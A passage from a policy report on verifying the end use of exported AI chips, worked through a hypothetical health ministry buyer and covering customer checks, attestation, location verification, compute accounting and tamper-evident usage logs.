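| 14 hours, from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. | 952 |
| 10 hours, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 1,333 |

An order for 1,000 chips is therefore reasonable if doctors want summaries on demand from early morning until evening. But the chips then sit idle for ten hours a night, so the interior ministry could misuse 10,000 chip-hours each night even if the order was based on an honest calculation of what the hospitals need.

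The seller could suggest a smaller order. Hospitals know most of their appointments a day ahead, so the system could prepare many summaries overnight and keep some chips free for emergencies. If the work were spread evenly over the day, about 700 chips would be enough, which is a quarter more than the average load needs. The ministry may still have a good reason to want 1,000, such as an expected rise in demand, and the seller should ask to see the forecast. A smaller order would cost less and leave fewer chips idle, but the night-time load would be harder to interpret because legitimate jobs would run at all hours.

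### Whether the site can run the chips

A buyer who doesn't have enough electricity for the chips may be planning to send them somewhere else. BIS therefore treats it as a warning sign if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the order. It advises sellers to get a signed statement from the data centre that it has these and that the end user has permission to operate there. Because a signed statement can be false, BIS also recommends a site visit or an independent auditor. Site visits can mislead too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment over an alleged smuggling scheme in which inspectors saw dummy servers.

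Suppose each of the ministry's chips draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and cooling adds 30 per cent. The 1,000 chips then need about 1.7 megawatts. The seller can compare this with the data centre's grid contract, recent electricity bills, cooling capacity and the free racks in Hall 2. If the site has only one megawatt to spare, it can run fewer than 600 of the chips, and the seller needs to know where the other 400 will go.

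Too much capacity can also be a reason for questions. BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, since they could rent out computing on a large scale to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The ministry's order is far below that level, but the threshold applies to the whole data centre, so the seller has to ask about the halls the ministry doesn't use.

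A site that passes the electricity check can run the chips where the ministry says they will be, but the check doesn't show what they will be used for.

### Resolving the warning signs

The seller has to resolve warning signs before the goods leave. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in its advice to data centres, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), that a counterparty's signature cannot by itself overcome other evidence of a violation. A seller who doubts the ministry's attestation therefore gains little from a second statement that repeats it. A fact from a source the ministry doesn't control would help more, or at least a document the ministry wrote for another purpose.

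Several of BIS's warning signs bear on the health ministry:

| Warning sign in the BIS guidance | The health ministry's position | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Probably true, as for many public bodies | A published plan for electronic patient records and a matching budget line |
| The installation address is unknown | The attestation names Hall 2 | A site visit and a rack plan |
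| A listed party has the same or a similar address | Depends on who else uses the building | The data centre's tenant list, screened name by name |
| The site cannot confirm its power, cooling or space | Depends on the free capacity | The grid contract and the cooling plant's specifications |
| A provider of rented computing cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Applies if the data centre rents out capacity | Its customer list, with each customer's ultimate parent |

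The first sign is weak evidence. BIS pairs it with a second, which covers customers who did receive such chips before October 2022 but whose purchases rose significantly afterward. Because demand for AI chips has grown so much, many honest customers will match one sign or the other. A seller who refused them all would have few customers left, and one who routinely dismissed these signs might also dismiss a serious one.

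The seller's own research may turn up better clues. For example, the interior ministry may have published a tender for face-matching software that will run in the same data centre. The health ministry might reply that the police have their own machines in Hall 1, and the seller can then ask for the purchase order. If the health ministry provides no evidence, the warning sign remains.

A refusal to sign is harder to interpret. BIS notes that unwillingness to confirm one of the requested facts may be a warning sign. But the reason can also be innocent. According to Morgan Lewis, customers in China, for example, may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests that each side instead promise to share accurate information that the other needs for its own compliance. That would work for a foreign ministry whose lawyers object to accepting US jurisdiction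 but not to answering the questions.

The seller must also not deliberately avoid hearing the answers. Avellar and Grunewald cite BIS's warning against such "self-blinding", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, so companies may have to make more of these judgements alone.

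After the checks, the seller can approve the sale, change it, apply for a licence if one is required, or refuse. The record of that decision should give the date of each list search, the evidence for each answer, the name of the person who accepted it, and the seller's reason for dismissing any warning sign. Morgan Lewis recommends a written procedure for "high probability" cases so that staff apply the same criteria each time, though it accepts that some of their judgements will be wrong. After delivery, an inspector can use the record to compare the tenant list on the day of the sale with the list a year later.

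### Forged certificates and hidden buyers

Arms exporters have relied on signed end-user certificates for decades, and dealers have learned to fake them. In October 2002 a UN panel of experts reported that Liberia, then under an arms embargo, had received more than 200 tonnes of weapons from Serbia that summer. The paperwork included a false Nigerian end-user certificate. Checking it with the Nigerian government, using independently obtained contact details, could have exposed the forgery. The same precaution would protect the seller from a forged letter in the health ministry's name. Cases like this show that forgery works, but not how common it is, because undetected forgeries aren't recorded.

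A buyer can also get past a thorough check without forgery by putting a real company between itself and the seller, because the check may cover only that company. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy AI chips from the chip designer or a server builder, while others buy from small resellers, who get their stock from a few large distributors. The designer and server builder are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips. Foreign resellers remain bound by US law, but tracing their sales may require foreign governments to help with company records and inspections.

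Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is the most prominent recent case. It took that name in March 2023 as it expanded its cloud business, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). Since 2023, it has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*.

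According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, and the company may not have broken the law. The case still shows how late a check can come, because Megaspeed had reportedly been acquiring chips for about two years by the time Nvidia stopped selling to it.

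According to the same statement, 17 defendants in six separate investigations have been charged over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, November 2026) reported that universities on a US blacklist had also obtained them. The simplest name search would flag a blacklisted university that ordered directly from an American seller, but the search doesn't help if the order is in someone else's name.

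One remedy is to pass the duty down the supply chain. BIS advises sellers to have customers promise to comply with US export rules and to impose the same rules on their own customers. Morgan Lewis reports that BIS has also made screening by the recipient a condition of some chip sales to China. If the health ministry buys through a local reseller, the seller can insist on a named end user, an attestation from the ministry itself and direct delivery to Hall 2. If the reseller objects that this reveals its customer to a competitor, the seller has to decide whether the sale is worth the risk without these safeguards.

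### What can change after the sale

A legitimate buyer with a real need for the goods can still break its promise to the seller. In 2003 and 2004, a Swiss manufacturer delivered about 225,000 hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates, which had promised not to re-export them. Some of them turned up in Syria in 2012. The Swiss government concluded that the Emirates had given part of the delivery to Jordan, and that the grenades had apparently reached Syria from there. A check before the sale would have confirmed that the buyer was a government whose army used grenades.

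The health ministry could pass every check in the same way. The seller would then know who the buyer was on the day of the sale, that the hospitals had enough work for the chips, and that Hall 2 could run them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend KYC checks as a screen before export but say the checks cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule covers a change of use after the original export, even by someone who took no part in that sale. But somebody still has to notice the change. If a new health minister lends 300 chips to the police a year after delivery, the seller could repeat all its checks on the ministry's identity, workload and electricity supply and get the same answers.

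## Building evidence into chips and data centres

After delivery, evidence of such a change has to come from the equipment or from someone who watches it. AI chips can already prove their identity and show which software they have started. They can also respond to timed signals, and the delay puts an upper limit on their distance from a known place. The data centre adds usage records and electricity readings. An inspector could use this evidence to learn that the 1,000 chips are genuine, roughly where they are and how heavily they are used, but would learn little about what they are used for.

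### Proving that a chip is genuine

Device attestation is a cryptographic proof from a chip of its identity and the software it runs. It relies on two linked keys. The manufacturer builds a different secret key into each chip and certifies a matching public key. Only the chip can sign a message with its secret key, but anyone who has the public key can check the signature. A check has four steps:

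1. The inspector's server sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that it started with, and attaches the random number.
3. The chip signs both with its secret key and sends them back.
4. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the reply contains the right number, and looks up the hash in a list of approved firmware.

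The random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply. A recording from the day the chip was installed would contain the wrong number.

The seller can challenge all 1,000 chips and compare the replies with the serial numbers in the health ministry's attestation. This would expose dummy servers like those in the 2026 smuggling indictment, because a dummy has no secret key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check serial-number labels as a quick screen, then confirm the result with device attestation from a chip that is switched on, because people can forge labels.

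Some chips will fail to reply for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, the health ministry would replace four or five of its chips a year. If 40 stopped replying, the seller would have good reason to ask for the broken ones back.

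A valid reply does not reveal who is using the chip or why, because the firmware sits beneath the applications and its hash stays the same whichever ones are running.

### Identifying the software without seeing the data

Confidential computing can extend the proof to the application. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes its usual form as a "trusted execution environment", an isolated area inside a computer. The hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The protection is meant to hold even if an intruder controls the operating system, so it also keeps out the data centre's administrators.

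The hardware can compute a hash of the program in the protected area and include it in the signed reply. The health ministry can keep the key to its patient records on a separate server, which releases the key only after receiving a reply with the approved summarising program's hash. An inspector can check the same reply without seeing patients' names.

A face-matching program in the protected area would produce an unlisted hash, as would a retrained model if the hash covered the weights. If interior ministry staff ran their program outside the protected area, the chips could not give a valid reply for the approved program during that time. Each check shows only what is running at that moment, so the inspector's server has to send challenges at unpredictable times, including at night.

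Checking the program's hash would not catch a detective who uses a doctor's password, because he is running the approved program. The hash also reveals little about use if that program is a general chat assistant, which will summarise a hospital file or an informant's report on request. The hash is far more informative if the program accepts only a patient number and returns only a summary.

Buyers should check what "attestation" means in sales material. RAND also uses the word for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, and for documents that record a model's approved uses. A supplier could offer either without a signed reply from a chip.

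Researchers have broken several hardware enclave protections in laboratories when they had physical access to the machine. The vendor statement repeated by RAND, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", is therefore too strong. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new firmware, so the inspector has to keep the list of approved versions up to date. A proof that depends on the hardware's secrets is weakest when someone has prolonged physical access to the chips, and the state data centre's staff will have them in their building for years.

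### Location by signal delay

A signed reply can also help to locate a chip, if the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 4 ms ÷ 2 = 400 km

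The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum calculated from the reply time, because cables don't run straight and both the network equipment and the chip's signing add delay. A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy. The server therefore sends many challenges and keeps the fastest reply.

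Suppose the seller uses a server in the capital, 30 kilometres from the state data centre, and the chip's fastest reply takes 0.9 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 90 kilometres of the server. If the nearest border is 150 kilometres from the server, the chip is inside the country. If the fastest reply took 4 milliseconds, the chip could be abroad, and the seller would need a second server elsewhere to narrow its location to the area within range of both.

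Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives a range of tens to hundreds of miles and counts the imprecision as an advantage for privacy, because the exchange reveals only a broad area and carries no private data. In the health ministry's case, the check could detect that chips had been shipped to another continent, but not that they had been moved from Hall 2 to a police building across town.

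The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and a network of trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, the network would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year. The rebuilding.tech proposal values 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so the network would cost at most 0.5 per cent of a chip's price each year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100.

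Chips can't reply to the check until they are installed and connected to a network, so Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can't detect diversion on the way to the buyer. The ministry also has a legitimate reason to keep a hospital system's chips off the internet. If it does so, the seller and the ministry need to agree on a connection that carries only challenges and replies, because otherwise every chip will look missing.

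Sources disagree about how easily a buyer could defeat the check. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective, meaning hard for even a well-resourced opponent to evade, but they also warn that someone who interferes with the network or the trusted servers could distort the measurements. According to rebuilding.tech, taking a chip offline is comparatively easy but would alert officials, whereas faking the location of thousands of chips may be feasible only for hostile states with physical access to them. This is less reassuring for this sale than for cases involving a smuggler with a shell company, because the buyer is a state and the chips are in its own building.

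### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has turned these techniques into a product called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first presented it as an optional service to help data centre operators keep their chips running, and announced its general release in May 2026. The operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to an online dashboard. According to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, the service is free, the agent's code is public, and device attestation works on two recent generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

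On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says the tool verifies the identity and location of products for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server readings and signal delay. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

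A state data centre that serves government departments may not count as a neocloud, so the health ministry might not have to enrol. The seller could make enrolment a condition of the sale. The contract would also have to give the inspector access to the readings, because the operator is normally the one who uses the dashboard. Otherwise, the data centre's director might be the only person who could see that 300 chips were running at full load every night.

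Buyers have reason to hesitate, because continuous readings of power and load can show a foreign company when a government is busy and how much computing it has. A signed reply and its timing reveal very little. The ministry's engineers can check what the agent collects by reading its public code, but they cannot use the code to check what Nvidia does with the readings afterwards.

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required chipmakers to include location technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department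 up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

Signal delay is only one way to comply with the March version of the bill. Commerce could also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site or statements from companies, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains. A chip could therefore comply without producing any new evidence itself. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines, which she says were shorter in the original version.

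In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Alphabet already tracks its in-house AI chips in a similar way. Alphabet controls the data centres that house those chips, so tracking them is easier than tracking chips that belong to someone else. Since November, though, Nvidia's own requirement has made it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least at the country level, which matters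 most in smuggling cases.

Another objection was that hackers might exploit a compulsory tracking feature, or that it might be used to switch chips off from abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft bill left out consumer hardware and barred features that would degrade cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The bill postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down or collecting detailed readings from it, until after a feasibility study.

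The bill is not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control bills in the text, which was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers. Congress was on track to pass the controls in the coming days,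 according to a Bloomberg report cited in *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The negotiated version may differ from the one the committee approved in March.

The March version concerns chips that end up in the wrong place, so the health ministry could comply even if the interior ministry used 300 chips every night, as long as the chips stayed in the right building.

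### Counting the computation

To notice the borrowed chips, an inspector has to measure how much they do. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing that cloud providers supply to each customer, with a formula also found in *Governing Through the Cloud* by Heim and colleagues:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data. If each of the health ministry's chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the total is

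1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations.

The chips would reach this total only if they worked day and night. The hospitals need less. Assume 22 working days in the month, with 200,000 summaries each, and 8 days with half as many. At four chip-minutes per summary, the monthly figures are:

| Use over 30 days | Chip-hours | Operations at 40% utilisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 1,000 chips, day and night | 720,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
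| The hospitals' summaries | 347,000 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Face matching on 300 chips from midnight to five | 45,000 | 6.5 × 10²² |

The face matching adds 13 per cent to the hospitals' total. An inspector who relied on operations alone could miss it, because utilisation is often an estimate. If the inspector assumed 45 per cent for the hospitals' jobs and the true figure was 40, the error would be almost as large as the misuse. Chip-hours are a better measure here, since the inspector can count them without knowing how efficiently each chip ran. Operations are more useful when a rule limits the computing used to train one model, because they allow fair comparison of old and new chips.

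Avellar and Grunewald propose that the cloud provider collect its records of which customer had which chips, add up each customer's jobs, and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. The provider would report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. If it could not measure utilisation, it could use a standard assumption or estimate it from the chips' electricity use. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such audits as medium, partly because a customer can spread its work over several providers. They suggest that providers share information to detect this, as banks do with fraud.

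The state data centre is in effect the provider here, and the two ministries are its customers. But it might not bill them, so there may be no invoices to compare with the usage records. Its staff also write those records and answer to the same government as the police, so the inspector needs at least one figure that the staff do not produce.

An electricity meter could provide evidence of chip use. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 300 busy chips draw 390 kilowatts, and cooling brings this to about half a megawatt. Idle chips also use some power, so the rise at midnight would be smaller, but it should still stand out in a hall where little else happens at night. The meter has to cover Hall 2 alone, because readings for the whole building would include whatever the police run in Hall 1. If a sealed meter showed heavy use every night and the usage records showed none, the inspector could ask about that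 specific discrepancy. A chip could also keep a secure count of its own work. The rebuilding.tech proposal lists such metering among the features BIS could reward, but warns that some hardware mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure.

### Inferring what the chips were doing

The total of 10²⁴ operations does not show what they are for. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (its numerical weights) for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The ministry's 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 5.8 trillion tokens, or run that model to read and write about 17 trillion tokens of hospital notes or intercepted messages.

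The pattern of activity over time can reveal more than the total. Chips training a large model together usually work in step, exchange results after each round, and save copies of the model at intervals. This can go on for weeks without a break. A system that answers doctors' requests is busy in the morning and quiet at night, and its chips need to exchange much less data. If the ministry's chips ran at a steady load from Friday evening to Monday morning, with heavy traffic between them, an inspector would have reason to suspect that someone was training a model.

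Researchers have tried to automate this kind of inference. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang and colleagues released labelled records of the processor and memory use of each job on a university computing cluster, and invited others to identify the type of job from them. They wanted to help operators use their machines more efficiently. The people who submitted those jobs had no reason to hide what they were doing, so good results on this data may not carry over to a ministry that has reason to hide its work.

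Newer training methods also make training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and then learns from their scores, so much of the computation looks like a finished model answering users. A classifier trained to recognise the regular pattern of older training methods could mistake reinforcement learning for a busy public service.

For the health ministry, a classifier that tells training from use would settle only one of the likely disputes. It could help expose an attempt to retrain the model on patient records. But summarising hospital files and matching faces are both uses of a finished model, so even a perfect classifier would put them in the same category. A more detailed classifier might tell images from text. That would be a useful clue, because the ministry has attested only to summaries, but it would not help if the police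 fed the system written reports.

### Supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1980s with supercomputers, which could both forecast the weather and help design nuclear weapons. India wanted an American Cray X-MP to predict the monsoon. After long negotiations, the US government approved a smaller model than India had asked for. It went into service in New Delhi at the end of the decade, under conditions meant to keep weapons researchers away from it.

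The security safeguard plans that BIS asked for in such cases could limit the machine to approved activities and named users, require logs of its use, and open those logs to the supplier or the US government. In the most sensitive cases, the supplier's staff could supervise the machine on site. An American engineer who knew the weather service's timetable could notice a long job that was not on it and ask who had submitted it. None of the chip features above can do this, because they record that work took place but not why.

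This kind of supervision suited a few very expensive machines, each with a small group of users. It would be possible, though costly, in the health ministry's single hall, but sellers could not station engineers beside every shipment of AI chips. Buyers also resented it. India set up its own supercomputer centre, C-DAC, in 1988 and completed its first large machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. It is hard to say how much of that effort was due to the conditions on the Cray and how much to the fear of being refused the next one. Sellers of AI chips also risk driving buyers to develop their own if the safeguards are too intrusive.

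As computers became faster and cheaper in the 1990s, the United States allowed many more exports and relied increasingly on visits after delivery. The defence authorisation act for 1998 required these visits for computers above a set speed in a long list of countries, including India and China. A visit could confirm that a computer was still in its room, but it was much harder to establish what the computer had been calculating for the past year.

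Later audits of the wider system found that visits were rare and often superficial. *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used*, a 2004 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, covered licences for all kinds of civilian goods with military uses. The Commerce Department had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and completed checks after shipment on 428 of them, about 6 per cent. The auditors also found that officials frequently did not check whether buyers met the licence conditions, that many officials lacked the technical training to do so, and that some buyers did not know the conditions.

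## Recording use in the model and the application

An inspector who wants to find out what a computer did last year needs a record that the software made at the time, because chips and electricity meters register only how much work took place. The application receives each request, along with the account that sent it and, in a medical system, the patient file it concerns. It can therefore record facts that let an inspector infer the purpose.

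### What an entry has to contain

A basic language model log lists the time of each request and the number of words in and out. To check the health ministry's attestation, an inspector needs entries that link each request to a person, a task and a data source.

| Field | A routine entry | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 10:42 to 10:46 | Whether the entries account for the chip-hours used |
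| User and role | Account 4471, hospital doctor | Whether the account belongs to a clinician on the staff register |
| Application | Record summariser, version 2.3 | Whether the request came through the approved program |
| Model version | Hash of the installed weights | Whether someone has replaced or retrained the model |
| Category of task | Summary of one patient's record | Whether the task is on the closed list |
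| Tools called | Fetch one record by patient number | Whether the model also searched, exported or sent anything |
| Data sources touched | Hospital records, one patient, in code | Whether the request reached other patients or another database |

A tool is any other program that the model can operate, such as a database search. When a model works as an agent, it may call dozens of tools to carry out one instruction, and the calls can reveal more about the purpose than the instruction does. An instruction such as "Prepare the file for tomorrow's meeting" could serve many purposes, but the purpose is much easier to guess if the model then queries the population register, the vehicle register and the hospital records for the same person.

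The task category is the least reliable field because someone has to assign it, and a user who picks from a menu can choose "summary" for anything. In a system with a single job, programmers can avoid this problem by deriving the category from the tool call, which shows, for example, that the application fetched one record and returned one summary. The operator of a general chat assistant can't do this and needs a person or another model to judge what each request was for.

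### Making changes visible

The staff of the state data centre could edit an ordinary log file in a minute. A tamper-evident log is a record of system activity built so that an inspector can detect later deletion or alteration. The usual method is to chain the entries together with hashes, the short fingerprints that the attestation also uses to identify software:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

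The function H computes each entry's fingerprint, or hash. If someone changes entry 5,000, its hash and every later hash change, because each hash depends on the one before it. An inspector who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 5,000. Deleting the entry also breaks the chain at that point.

The chain alone won't stop an administrator who controls the whole file. He can change the entry and recompute all the later hashes, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes. The system therefore needs two more steps:

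1. Every ten minutes, the application signs the latest hash with a secret key that the administrators cannot extract from the hardware.
2. It sends the signed hash to someone outside the building, such as an accredited auditor.

The hash is 32 bytes long and contains no readable information about patients. When the auditor visits, she recomputes the chain from the log and compares it with the hashes she already holds. To avoid detection, the administrator would have to make his change within ten minutes of the original entry, before the next hash was sent out. The auditor would also notice if the hashes stopped arriving.

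A related structure lets the ministry disclose one disputed entry without revealing the rest. The software hashes the day's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. For 200,000 entries, the auditor needs about 18 of these hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to that day's log.

None of this proves anything about activity that nobody logged. If interior ministry staff start their own face-matching program on 300 chips, the summarising application doesn't record it. The application's log is still complete and correctly signed, so it passes the auditor's comparison. Device attestation can confirm that the logging version of the application is running on a chip at a given moment. Chip-hour totals can reveal the unlogged use, because no log entry would account for the 1,500 chip-hours that face matching uses each night.

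An entry can also be authentic but misleading. If a detective uses a doctor's password, the signed record will name the doctor as the user.

### Full text or labels

Logging the full text of every request and answer would resolve many disputes about what the system was used for. It would also create a second store of the country's medical histories, and a police officer who gained access to the log would have the information that the attestation was supposed to keep from him.

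A log of labels is much smaller and less dangerous. At one kilobyte per entry, the labels for 50 million summaries a year take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The hospitals can keep the text in the patients' own files, while the log stores a hash of each summary combined with a random number, so nobody can test guesses against it. In a dispute, the hospital produces the summary and the random number, and the auditor checks that they match the hash.

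Where the requests are free text, software can assign the labels. Anthropic and OpenAI already analyse their customers' conversations this way. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Anthropic's model writes a short description of each conversation without personal details, groups similar descriptions, and removes groups that contain too few users. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations. The researchers tested Clio on roughly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. They then applied it to a million real conversations.

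*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study for OpenAI, used automatic classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations without the researchers reading the messages. Three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80 per cent of use.

These methods suit questions about large numbers of users. Anthropic has also used Clio to find coordinated abuse, in which many accounts make similar requests. But a rule that hides small groups to protect privacy may also hide a few police officers, and a method that is accurate on common topics may not be accurate on rare ones. Suppose the health ministry's system accepted free text and the police sent 20 improper requests a day among 200,000. A classifier that caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 2,018 alerts a day. Fewer than one in a hundred would point to an improper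 request, so the auditor could use the classifier to choose what to examine but not to prove a breach.

### Retention, keys and storage

The ministry should keep the log entries for at least the two years the attestation covers, so that an auditor can compare one year with the next. It should delete any stored text much sooner, perhaps after 30 days, unless someone has opened a dispute about it.

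A permanent log can conflict with a duty to delete. Italian law requires the secret services to destroy what they intercept. In *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), COPASIR, the Italian parliament's committee on the services, reports hearing that modern interception tools save data that the services cannot erase without the supplier's help. The committee asked parliament to consider new rules. A technical remedy is for the software to encrypt each piece of content with its own key, which staff destroy when the law requires it. The content becomes unreadable, but its hash stays in the chain and the rest of the log can still be verified.

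The log also needs codes in place of patients' names. A plain hash of the patient number would be easy to reverse, because in a country of ten million people anyone could hash every possible number in seconds and match the results. The application should add a secret key to the hash. Whoever holds that key can identify the patients. The police could pressure the data centre's staff for it, and a foreign seller could use it to find out who has been in hospital, so the hospitals' own records office is a better holder. Any text in the log can be encrypted with a key split between the ministry and the auditor, so that neither can read it alone.

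Encrypting the log makes it easier to decide where to store it. One copy can stay in Hall 2 and another can go to the auditor or even the seller, who can keep it but not read it. The second copy protects the log against both fire and tampering by an administrator.

Encryption doesn't fully protect a government's secrets. The number of requests, their timing and the role of the person who made them can reveal an operation even if nobody sees the text. For example, a foreign seller could infer that a raid is coming from a rise in a border unit's activity the night before. A health ministry can accept this exposure fairly easily, since the reasons for hospital activity are well known. A defence ministry might let an inspector read the log only inside its building and refuse to let any copy leave.

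### What remains checkable in each form of delivery

In a hosted system, the seller writes the log on its own machines, so the buyer cannot alter it. But a buyer's application, such as one run by a health ministry, often sends all requests through a single account. The seller's log will then list every request under the ministry's name, with nothing about who made it, unless the application also passes on a code for each user's role.

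Confidential computing leaves the seller with even less evidence of purpose, because it hides the requests themselves. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that at least two American providers offered it in April 2026 in data centres in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. CNAS proposes public financing to offset part of the extra cost of confidential computing in fields such as health and defence. The seller can recover some evidence of purpose by putting the logging code inside the protected area and letting it release only the seven fields. The ministry's engineers can inspect the code before they agree.

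When the buyer operates the system, the log sits on the buyer's servers. The buyer's staff can also bypass the application and send requests straight to the model server, which loads the weights and computes the answers. The seller should therefore build a log into both the application and the model server. If the application recorded 200,000 requests in a day and the model server recorded 215,000, then 15,000 requests did not come through the application. The model server's log would show which program sent them if the server requires each program to identify itself with a signature.

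Logging is weakest for models with released weights, because users can remove a logging feature from the official version or run the model with other serving software that keeps no log. CNAS says that independence from American servers makes open models attractive to foreign buyers, but acknowledges that these models weaken commercial control and safeguards.

The developer still has its licence terms. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 do not restrict the purpose of use. Other licences forbid certain uses. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, excluded military applications. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had nonetheless adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised. The breach came to light because the researchers had published papers about it, and a secret police department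 is unlikely to publish papers about its own use of a model.

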